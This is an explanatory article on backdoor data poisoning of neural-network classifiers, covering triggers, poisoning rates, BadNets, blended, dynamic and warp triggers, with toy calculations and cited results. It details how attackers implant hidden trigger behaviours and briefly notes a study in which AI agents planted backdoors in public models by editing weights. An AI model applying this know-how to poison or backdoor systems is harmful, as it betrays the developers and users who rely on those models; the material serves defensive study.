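# Backdoor data poisoning in vision, speech and text: triggers and detection by activation clustering

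## What is a backdoor poisoning attack?

Suppose a company uses face recognition to unlock its doors, and the system identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as one particular employee. It identifies people without those glasses as reliably as other face recognition systems do.

Someone caused this fault deliberately by adding a few photographs to the system's training data, each showing a person in those glasses and labelled with the chosen employee's name. This is a backdoor poisoning attack. *Data poisoning* means altering or adding training examples to change what a model learns. A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries the *trigger*, which here is the glasses but can also be a pattern, another object, a sound, a phrase or a transformation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the glasses attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks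 on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They compared it with the older kind of backdoor in computer security, which is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows a secret password. A poisoned model contains no such code, because the company's own training procedure creates the backdoor from the poisoned data.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to an employee or an email to "spam" or "not spam". Engineers collect training examples, each an input paired with a label for its class, and use a training procedure to fit the classifier to them instead of writing the rules by hand.

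The classifiers at issue here are neural networks, which are long formulas with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the label, and computes a penalty, the loss, which grows with the gap between the two. Then it nudges the weights in whatever direction makes the loss smaller, and moves on to the next example. Over many rounds it is looking for the weights that minimise the sum

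loss(example 1) + loss(example 2) + … + loss(example *N*).

The procedure treats every example in that sum the same way, whether the personnel department took the photograph or an attacker added it, and whether the label is correct or incorrect.

The network computes its output in stages, called layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the first papers on backdoors in neural networks, write the work of a single layer as

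*a*ᵢ = φ(*W*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers that arrives from the layer before (for the first layer, the brightness values of the image's pixels). The layer forms weighted sums of those numbers, using the weights *W*ᵢ, adds the constants *b*ᵢ, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function φ. The numbers that come out are the layer's *activations*. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden, and the activations of the last hidden layer, which also go by the name of *features*, deserve a symbol of their own, *h*. The network's output is

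*y* = softmax(*Vh* + *c*),

where *V* and *c* are one more set of weights and constants, and softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

A photograph affects the classification only through *h*. Suppose *h* holds 512 numbers. Each photograph is then a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the *feature space*, and the last step of the computation divides that space into regions with flat boundaries, one for each class. A photograph receives the chosen employee's name if it lands anywhere in that employee's region, even far from the employee's genuine photographs. Photographs of strangers wearing the glasses can therefore share a label with the employee's genuine photographs but form a separate cluster, and a defender who looks at the features may see both clusters.

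Whether poisoned examples separate in this way depends on the attack and has to be tested. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which sorts attacks by how much the attacker controls, notes that poisoning influences the model only through the data and can leave separable signatures in what the model has learned.

### Terms and measures

The *target label* is the output that the attacker wants for inputs with the trigger. A *source class* is the true class of an input that the model misclassifies because of the trigger. In the glasses example, the target label is the chosen employee's name, and every other employee is a source class. If the attacker only wants stop signs to be read as speed limits, stop signs are the only source class.

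The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that are poisoned, measured over either the whole training set or a single class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines both versions. Suppose the company trained on 90 photographs of each of 100 employees, 9,000 in all, and the attacker added 10 more, all labelled as the same employee. The poisoning rate is then 10 in 9,010, or about 0.11%, of the whole set, but 10 in 100, or 10%, of the target class. The rate within the class is the one that matters to a defender who examines the training set class by class.

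*Clean accuracy* is the trained model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of test inputs with the trigger to which the model gives the target label. An attacker wants both to be high.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over the whole test set, whereas Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. The stricter definition is better because, under the looser one, a model without a backdoor gets credit for classifying those inputs correctly. The difference is negligible when the classes are 100 employees, but an accurate model without a backdoor would score about 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two.

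### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

The figures below are invented. They compare an honestly trained model with a backdoored one in the company of 100 employees.

| Test photographs | What the tester counts | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary photographs, ten of each employee | Correct identifications (clean accuracy) | 970 (97.0%) | 968 (96.8%) |
| 990 photographs of the other 99 employees in the trigger glasses | Identified as the chosen employee (attack success rate) | 2 (0.2%) | 950 (96.0%) |
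| 990 photographs of the same 99 employees in different glasses | Identified as the chosen employee | 2 (0.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |

Ordinary testing measures only the first row. In the practice Gu and colleagues describe, a customer sets aside a validation set, meaning labelled examples not used in training, and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. Both models here would pass. The backdoored one makes two more mistakes in a thousand, but at this level of accuracy chance alone moves the count by about five. Even if one of the thousand photographs showed the glasses that trigger the backdoor, the result would be one extra error among about thirty, which nobody would investigate.

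The test in the second row would reveal the backdoor immediately, but only someone who already knows the trigger can run it. A tester who suspected eyewear but tried a different pair of glasses would get the result in the third row and conclude that nothing was wrong. Chen and colleagues use the attack's success rate with the wrong glasses as a separate measure. An effective attack should have a rate of zero, which keeps the backdoor hidden and stops other people from using it.

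### Two attacks that resemble it

Data poisoning is older than backdoors, and most early attacks aimed only to make the model worse at everything. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this availability poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST. In one early example, attackers fed a spam filter spam messages full of words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block mail that people wanted.

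Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages, in the hope that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it and that models trained on it will perform worse. Such attacks are easy to notice when they succeed because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, a large drop in accuracy appears in the standard performance figures that developers already monitor. They also tend to require a lot of poisoned data. Chen and colleagues remark that earlier work mostly assumed a significant share of the training set, such as 20%. A backdoor attack is meant to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, so it avoids this drop in accuracy, and it usually needs less poisoned data.

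(The NIST taxonomy also has a category of targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few specific inputs that the attacker picked in advance. It resembles a backdoor but has no trigger that the attacker could carry over to new inputs.)

The other related attack is the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong, without interfering with its training. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there by the attacker. Researchers have used glasses for both attacks. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that fooled face recognition with adversarial glasses, which had to be specially crafted for each wearer. That kind of attacker is limited to weaknesses the model already has, but a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger, and so can buy an ordinary pair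 in a shop and lend it to a friend.

Preventing adversarial examples would therefore not necessarily prevent backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even then, because a neural network is supposed to recognise some property of an input and treat that input specially.

Models also learn accidental shortcuts from honest data, such as an association between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like planted triggers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call them "natural" trojans (*trojan* is another word for a backdoor) and found that they complicate defence. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Because shortcuts can arise by accident, detecting a suspicious one does not prove that someone planted it.

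### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker is a data contributor, who controls only some of the training examples. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, the contributor can alter the images they supply and, where the attack requires it, the labels, but has no control over the model or the training. Chen and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who knows neither the model's design nor any of the company's own training examples, and can add only a few examples.

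Only some contributors can also set the labels. In a *dirty-label attack*, the poisoned examples carry a wrong label, as when a stranger in the glasses appears under the employee's name. In a *clean-label attack*, they keep a label that looks correct to a human. Dirty-label attacks are easier, but Guo and colleagues point out that anyone who inspects the training set can readily spot the wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues write that clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned examples, but consider them the more realistic threat. In malware detection, for instance, attackers can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus software or some other outside method assigns the labels.

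A malicious trainer controls the whole training run. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the typical victim, who has a clean dataset and a chosen model design but lacks the computing power to train the model, and so pays someone else to do it. The trainer can add poisoned examples and can also change the loss or any other part of the procedure to implant the backdoor. The customer won't find the attack by inspecting their own dataset, because that dataset is clean.

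Finally, an attacker may control only the published weights of a finished model that other people download and use. Such an attacker may not need to train anything. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in publicly available models by editing the weights directly.

Most of what follows concerns the data contributor. In this case, the poisoned examples are still in the victim's training set, so whoever trains the model can run them through the network and look at their features. That approach is of little use against tampered weights because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, the tampering may leave no clear signature in the training data. The other two attackers are also important. The IARPA programme concentrated on checking finished models because many organisations acquire their models from outside and never see the data.

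### Where untrusted data gets in

Few large training sets come from a single trusted source. Some developers crowdsource examples or labels from the public, others scrape the web, and some systems keep learning from whatever their users send them. Reese and colleagues describe a weakness that a speaker presented at a security conference in 2023. Large collections are sometimes spread over many web domains, and an attacker who buys one that has expired can serve altered files to everyone who still downloads from it. Developers also download ready-made datasets from public repositories, where an attacker can upload a poisoned one.

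Collecting all the training data in-house gives only limited protection. Chen and colleagues designed their attack with an insider in mind, and because it needs at most a few dozen photographs, one compromised member of the data-collection team could carry it out.

Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases of real poisoning. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after it had spent less than a day learning from Twitter users. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. And someone submitted variants of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would misclassify that family. These cases show that outsiders can reach training data, but Vassilev and colleagues describe no hidden trigger in any of them. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not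 then being seen in the wild, but that this did not guarantee safety. The evidence on backdoors therefore comes almost entirely from researchers who attacked their own models.

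## How do a few relabelled examples implant a hidden behaviour?

In a basic dirty-label attack, the attacker copies some training examples, adds the trigger to each copy, changes its label to the target label, and slips the copies into the training set. The victim then trains the model as usual.

An attacker can also alter existing examples instead of adding copies. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write out this version. Either way, the attacker does not have to build high clean accuracy or a high attack success rate into the training procedure, because the ordinary loss already covers both:

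total loss = (sum over clean examples) + (sum over poisoned examples).

The first sum is small only if the model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, and the second only if it gives the target label to inputs with the trigger. Training minimises the total, so a model flexible enough to do both will usually learn to do both.

A sufficiently flexible model can learn the backdoor with little damage to its ordinary performance, because the two sums barely compete. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) multiplied the second sum by a number β and gradually raised β from 0, which gives an unpoisoned model, to 1, which gives a fully poisoned one. In sufficiently flexible models, the loss on clean test inputs stayed almost constant, even when the attacker had poisoned a large share of the training set.

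### A model with two weights

A toy model shows why the two sums compete so little. Suppose a filter has to decide whether an email is legitimate (label 1) or spam (label 0). The content of an email is *c* = +1 if it is legitimate and *c* = −1 if it is spam. The trigger is some odd character that nobody normally uses, and *b* is 1 if the email contains it and 0 if not. (These letters have nothing to do with the ones in the earlier formulas for a network's layers.) The filter computes a score, known as a logit,

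*s* = *w*·*c* + *v*·*b*,

and converts it into a probability that the email is legitimate, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training has to find the two weights, *w* and *v*.

With clean emails only, *b* is always 0, so *v* has no effect on the loss and stays at its starting value, say 0. Training raises *w*. Suppose *w* has reached 4 when the attacker's emails arrive. These are spam messages (*c* = −1) that contain the odd character (*b* = 1) and are labelled as legitimate (label 1). The filter gives them a probability of only 0.018 of being legitimate, so their loss is large, and the easiest way to reduce it is to raise *v*.

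| Email | *c* | *b* | Probability of "legitimate" with *w* = 4, *v* = 0 | With *w* = 4, *v* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | +1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Spam | −1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Spam with the trigger | −1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

Once *v* reaches 8, the filter lets spam with the trigger through, and its predictions for clean emails are exactly what they were.

In a training step with the usual loss for this kind of model, each example pushes each weight by (label − *p*) times the number that the weight multiplies. With 1,000 clean emails and 10 poisoned ones, the clean emails don't change *v*, because their *b* is zero, while the poisoned ones push it up by 10 × 0.982, or about 9.8. The poisoned emails also push *w* down by 9.8, which would damage the filter, but the clean emails push *w* up by 1,000 × 0.018, or about 18. By the time *v* is 8, the poisoned emails' downward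 push on *w* has shrunk to about 0.2.

The clean data therefore counteract changes to *w* but not to *v*, so a few poisoned examples can be enough. In the toy example, even a single poisoned email would implant the backdoor if training went on for long enough.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version of this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If the trigger uses a direction in which the clean data do not vary, such as a pixel that is always black, one sufficiently strong poisoned example can implant a backdoor in a linear model without changing its predictions on clean inputs. They also proved that one example can suffice when the clean data do vary in that direction, and for some multilayer networks. In the general case, however, larger training sets require a stronger example. An example that extreme might be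 easy to filter out, but Peinemann and colleagues deliberately did not address that question.

### The same attack on real images

The toy is a small case of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, attacked a full-sized version with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small greyscale image. They also attacked two other models that are not deep networks: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted pixels in a similar way, and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

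Each classifier was trained on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and every poisoned image was labelled class 0. Poisoned images made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the whole training set. The attack success rate, measured on test images from the other nine classes, was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 combinations.

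They also ran a useful comparison, in which they gave the same share of the images random wrong labels and added no trigger. These are the MNIST results at 20%:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, honest training | Clean accuracy, random wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
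| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Random wrong labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by seven percentage points, but wrong labels paired with a trigger barely lowered it. The toy example suggests that this is because a model can fit the attacker's labels by putting weight on the white square. Random errors have no common cause, so fitting them distorts the weights that ordinary images depend on. However, the backdoor did lower the SVM's clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 3.3 points at the 20% rate.

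This experiment shows that a backdoor does not require a deep network, but not that a few examples suffice. Even the 5% rate means 400 poisoned images, which in Fashion-MNIST would make up a third of the target class. The evidence that far fewer can work comes from elsewhere, including a face recognition attack with 57 poisoned examples.

### What makes a backdoor harder to implant

In the toy example, nothing counteracts the growth of *v*. Real training usually includes something that does, most often *weight decay*, an extra term in the loss that penalises large weights.

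Suppose we add a penalty on *w*² + *v*² to the toy filter's loss, just strong enough to hold *w* at 4 when the filter trains on 1,000 clean emails. A single poisoned email no longer works, because the penalty keeps *v* small too. If we solve for the weights that minimise the loss, we find that it takes about 31 poisoned emails before the filter accepts spam with the trigger more often than not. If the trigger is twice as strong (*b* = 2 instead of 1), about nine are enough.

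Doubling the strength therefore cuts the number needed to somewhat over a quarter. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive the general rule for linear models. At low poisoning rates, the required trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the share of the source class that the attacker has poisoned. An attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. But they find that in a simple model that learns its own features, as deep networks do, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Their experiments with neural networks on three image datasets agree in direction, since networks that could adapt their features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than networks with frozen features. Risk estimates based on linear models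 will therefore tend to be too low.

But a stronger trigger in the training data can also make the attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can use any strength in training but only a fixed strength later, for instance because a sticker on a road sign has to be small. They proved for a class of linear models that the attack's success rises with the training strength up to a point and then falls. Weight decay explains this in the toy example. If *b* is enormous in the poisoned emails, a tiny *v* is enough to fit them, but it has almost no effect on an email in which *b* is 1. They saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned.

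Limited capacity is another obstacle, since the model must learn the backdoor on top of its ordinary task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of groups of irrelevant inputs a model can label arbitrarily while still classifying every ordinary input correctly. They showed that some learning problems have no such capacity, which makes a backdoor of the kind they define impossible. They also described a case in which the attack is detectable because some training error always remains. This happens when the trigger is smaller than the gap between the two classes and the learner limits the size of the weights accordingly, because no weights within that limit can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

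Neural networks usually have more capacity than they need, and results from Cinà and colleagues suggest that extra capacity helps the attacker. They took two pretrained object-recognition networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, and trained them further on a ten-class set of photographs, 5% of which they had poisoned. After ten passes through the data, ResNet-18 gave the attacker's label to 42% of test images with the trigger and ResNet-50 to 72%. After 50 passes, the figures were 53% and 81%. They also found settings for simpler classifiers that kept clean accuracy high while the backdoor mostly failed, but fewer settings did so when the trigger was larger or more visible. Regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints on a model's complexity) is therefore a partial defence at best.

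In Manoj and Blum's analysis, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the share needed becomes tiny as the training set grows. There is some evidence that language models behave this way. But their main attack results assume training without weight decay. In the toy example, doubling both the clean data and the weight-decay penalty doubles the number of poisoned emails required, which keeps the share constant. Whether an attacker needs a fixed number or a fixed share seems to depend on how the penalty scales with the data, and neither rule is safe to assume for every model.

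Finally, the attack can fail if the trigger is too common in clean data. Suppose the odd character also appears in 90 ordinary spam messages, correctly labelled as spam. To the filter, these look identical to the attacker's ten emails (*c* = −1, *b* = 1), which are labelled legitimate. The best-fitting filter therefore gives such messages only a 10% probability of being legitimate, and the attack fails. Flynn and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their linear models, a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least.

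A trigger may resemble a real feature of a class, such as a wheel for the class "car". Seddik and Seddik point out that a classifier trained on clean data already responds to this kind of trigger, so the attacker may need no poisoned examples. They don't count this as a backdoor. The clean model's response is one reason to compare any attack success rate with the rate for a model trained on clean data.

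### Which labels to change

The toy has only two classes, so there is little choice about which examples to relabel. With ten digits there are several possibilities.

| Attack | Inputs that the trigger affects | Label they receive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Every class except the target | One target label | Any digit becomes a 0 |
| Source-specific | One or a few chosen source classes | Usually one target label | 1s and 7s become 5s, other digits stay as they are |
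| Single-target, as Gu and colleagues use the term | One source class | One target label | 1s become 5s |
| All-to-all | Every class | A different label for each source class | 1s become 2s, 2s become 3s, and so on |
| Random-target | Every class | Any wrong label | A stop sign becomes some other sign |

Khan and Abusaqer's attack was all-to-one, meaning that any image with the trigger should be classified as 0. This is the simplest kind of attack for a model to learn, because the rest of the image hardly matters when the trigger is present.

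A source-specific attack, in which the trigger should work on only one class, also requires training examples of other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. If the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of 1s and relabels them as 5s, the training data contain no 3s with the trigger, and the model may well classify those as 5s too. A high success rate on the source class does not show whether the backdoor is limited to that class, because it does not measure the trigger's effect on other classes.

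Some models cannot learn an all-to-all attack. In the toy model, the attack would need to classify spam with the trigger as legitimate, which requires *v* to be greater than *w*, and legitimate email with the trigger as spam, which requires *v* to be less than −*w*. No value of *v* does both when *w* is positive. Cinà and colleagues met this limit with linear models and had to use a separate trigger for each class. A network with hidden layers can learn the attack because its neurons can respond to combinations of content and trigger.

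### BadNets

Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can learn all-to-all backdoors with no change to their design. They began with MNIST and a small convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image to detect patterns. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, just as *b* = 0 for all clean emails.

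In the all-to-all attack, the network was trained to label each digit with the trigger as the next digit. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the honest network, and failed to give the attacker's label for only 0.56% of images with the trigger. In single-target attacks using the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of different digits, this failure rate was never above 0.09%, and the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's.

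Gu and colleagues acted as a malicious trainer in these experiments, though the results are often cited as evidence about poisoned data. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the backdoor, which someone who only contributes data could not do. They also used many poisoned examples, and describe the attack as succeeding even when poisoned images made up "only" 10% of the training set.

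The second experiment used photographs of US road signs, which the network had to locate and then classify as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were digital stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The single-target attack was meant to make the network classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
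|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that these networks would pass validation because their average accuracy is high. But in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points (middle column), which a tester who checked each class separately could have noticed.

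A random-target version of the attack also used the yellow square. A network trained on clean data correctly classified 82.0% of signs with that sticker, while the backdoored network correctly classified 1.3%.

Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was early evidence that a backdoor learned from digitally edited images can respond to a real object, but it came from one photograph of one sign. The 95% is the network's confidence in its answer, not a success rate.

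### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The toy model receives the trigger bit *b* directly, but a real network receives only pixels, so it must also learn to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues looked for this detector inside their networks. In the digit networks, they found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles and the network has to build its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer of the random-target network, three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not change the other neurons' activations.

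Seddik and Seddik's more recent theory gives a reason to expect such neurons. Their model has a single neuron, which responds to one direction in the input. When they trained all its weights on poisoned data, that direction largely aligned with the trigger, reaching between 60% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap. In their analysis, this alignment also lets the backdoor work with a much weaker trigger.

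Such a detector can remain in a model after it is adapted to a new task. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who downloads the backdoored US model and adapts it to Swedish road signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The customer keeps the convolutional layers and replaces the final three layers with new ones trained from scratch on clean Swedish data.

| Model after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
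|---|---|---|
| From the honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the backdoored US model, with the trigger neurons' input weights multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoored model was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the model without a backdoor, so the customer would have had no reason to complain. The backdoored model's accuracy fell by about 13 points when the trigger sticker was present. The trigger neurons were in the layers the customer kept, and they still fired when the sticker appeared.

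The backdoor was much weaker than before, though, probably because the trigger neurons never fired while the new final layers were being trained. Those layers therefore learned no particular response to them, and the sticker now caused scattered mistakes. The last row of the table supports the idea that these neurons were responsible. When Gu and colleagues amplified them before handing the model over, accuracy dropped by a further 16 points on signs with the trigger and by almost seven points on clean signs.

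## What can serve as a trigger in an image?

The white square, the few bright pixels and the yellow sticker described so far were small and conspicuous, but the training procedure doesn't require triggers to be either. A trigger can be too faint for most people to notice, can differ from one image to the next, and doesn't have to appear in the training images.

### Patches, blends and pasted objects

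A digital image is a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such values for each pixel. Chen and colleagues give one formula that covers three common ways of adding a trigger. Let *x* be the original value of a pixel and *k* the value of the trigger pattern at the same position. The mask is the set of pixels that the trigger covers, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The new value is

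*x*′ = α*k* + (1 − α)*x* inside the mask,

*x*′ = *x* outside it.

A patch has α = 1 and a small mask, so the pattern replaces part of the image. A pasted accessory, such as glasses added to a photograph of a face, also has α = 1, but its mask has the shape of the accessory. A blend has a small α and a mask that covers the whole image, so the pattern is faintly visible everywhere.

Here is the effect on single pixels at places where the pattern is white (*k* = 255):

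| Original value | Patch (α = 1), inside the mask | Patch, outside the mask | Blend (α = 0.1), anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 255 | 20 | 43.5 |
| 100 | 255 | 100 | 115.5 |
| 200 | 255 | 200 | 205.5 |

Inside the mask, a pixel changes by α(*k* − *x*). The pixel that starts at 100 changes by 155 with the patch and by 15.5 with the blend. However, a three-by-three patch changes nine pixels of a 32-by-32 image, while the blend changes all 1,024. If every pixel started at 100 and the pattern were white throughout, the changes would total 1,395 for the patch and 15,872 for the blend. A network that computes weighted sums of pixels can detect many small changes as easily as a few large ones.

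Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested how faint a trigger could be. A small block on a handwritten digit worked every time at an opacity (α) of 0.5 or higher, and less reliably below that. When the trigger covered the whole image, an α of 0.1 was enough for a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The model's accuracy on clean images was 91.7%, compared with 92% for a model backdoored with opaque triggers.

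The attacker can also use different values of α for the training images and the attack. Chen and colleagues recommend a small value in training, where someone may inspect the images, and a large one in the attack, because they found that success rises with α. For glasses, they used 0.2 in training and 1 in the attack. A value of 1 matches what a camera would record if someone wore a real pair.

### Triggers that change from one image to the next

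Salem and colleagues point out that a defender who finds a single image with a fixed trigger can extract the trigger and use it to repair the model. A dynamic trigger makes this harder.

In their simplest attack, each poisoned image gets a new block of random pixels in one of four permitted positions, so *k* and the mask in the formula both change every time. The attack success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Clean accuracy stayed the same on MNIST and CelebA and fell by less than two points on CIFAR-10. They also backdoored a CIFAR-10 model for all ten labels by giving each label its own region of the image, so that the position of the block determined the output. That model had a clean accuracy of 92%, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor.

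The network must have learned some property that the blocks share. It cannot have memorised them, because the blocks in the test were new and a five-by-five block with 256 possible brightness levels per pixel can take 256²⁵ forms, or about 10⁶⁰. Roughness is a plausible candidate. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but two independent random values between 0 and 255 differ by about 85 on average. A filter that responds to large differences between neighbours would therefore detect random blocks it has never seen. Training favours such a filter because it reduces the loss on all the poisoned images at once, whereas a filter tuned to one block would reduce the loss on only one image.

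A network can learn only a limited amount of variation in a trigger. In a more elaborate version of the attack, a second network generates the blocks. This version worked as well with eight or 16 permitted positions as with four, but clean accuracy and attack success both dropped sharply when Salem and colleagues allowed every position. On MNIST, it was fully reliable only when poisoned images made up 30% of the whole training set, or about 10% if the attacker had trained the generator beforehand. A data contributor could use either the random blocks or a generator trained beforehand, though few contributors supply a tenth of a training set.

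Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, went further and gave every image a trigger of its own that should not work on any other image. A generator network *g* takes an image *x* and produces its trigger, *g*(*x*). The classifier trains on three kinds of example:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| An ordinary image *x* | Correct |
| *x* with its own trigger, *g*(*x*) | Target label |
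| *x* with another image's trigger, *g*(*x*′) | Correct |

Because of the last row, the classifier cannot succeed by recognising any set of patterns. The trigger *g*(*x*′) has to produce the target label on *x*′ and the correct label on *x*, so a detector that looks only at the trigger must get one of them wrong. The network has to learn whether the trigger and the image belong together. To stop the generator from producing the same trigger for everything, the loss also includes the term

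‖*x* − *x*′‖ / ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖,

which becomes large when two different images receive similar triggers.

On CIFAR-10 images and triggers that the network had never seen, clean accuracy was 94.65% and the attack success rate was 99.32%. When an image carried another image's trigger, the network still classified it correctly 88.16% of the time, about six points below its clean accuracy, so it had learned the matching rule well but not perfectly. On German road signs, the three figures were 99.27%, 99.84% and 96.80%. The attacker must control training, because the generator and the classifier learn together. They must also run the generator again for every image they want misclassified.

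### Triggers that transform the whole image

A functional trigger changes the entire image according to a rule. One of the simplest is a faint wave. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added to the pixel in row *i* and column *j* the value

*v*(*i*, *j*) = Δ sin(2π*jf*/*m*),

where *m* is the number of columns, *f* is the number of waves across the image and Δ is their strength. The row number does not appear on the right-hand side, so the result is a set of soft vertical stripes. With 32 columns, *f* = 6 and Δ = 20, the first four columns change by about +18, +14, −8 and −20. For handwritten digits, which have a plain dark background, they used a ramp instead, *v*(*i*, *j*) = *j*Δ/*m*, which brightens the image gradually from left to right.

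On road signs, the attack added the wave to 20% of the target class. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% in every class, and the attack success rate was between 26% and 93%, depending on the target sign and the wave's strength at test time. These figures overstate the attack's success across all signs, because each is an average over the seven most easily attacked of the 15 other signs. On digits, with 30% of the target class poisoned, the success rate for four different target digits was between 49% and 73% when the ramp was as strong as in training, and between 87% and 92% with a much stronger ramp. Clean accuracy was above 97%. The attack needed so many poisoned images partly because they all kept their correct labels.

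A warp adds no pattern at all. Nguyen and Tran, who considered earlier triggers (including their own generated ones) easy for people to spot, introduced this attack a year later. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, construct the warp as follows:

1. Lay a coarse grid of control points over the image, four by four in their experiments, and give each point a random shift.
2. Scale the shifts so that their average size equals a chosen strength.
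3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points, so that every position *p* in the image has its own small shift, *M*(*p*).
4. Limit the shifts so that none of them reaches outside the image.

The new image is *x*′(*p*) = *x*(*p* + *M*(*p*)), so each pixel takes its value from a point slightly to one side. If that point falls between pixels, its value is a weighted average of the pixels around it. With a shift of half a pixel to the right, a pixel in a plain area where both neighbours are 100 stays at 100, but at an edge between 100 and 200 the new value is 150. The same warp therefore changes different pixels in different images, so no fixed pattern *k* can describe it.

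Nguyen and Tran controlled the training and warped about 10% of the images. Their attack had a success rate of 99.55% on CIFAR-10 and 98.78% on road signs, with clean accuracies of 94.15% and 98.97%, respectively.

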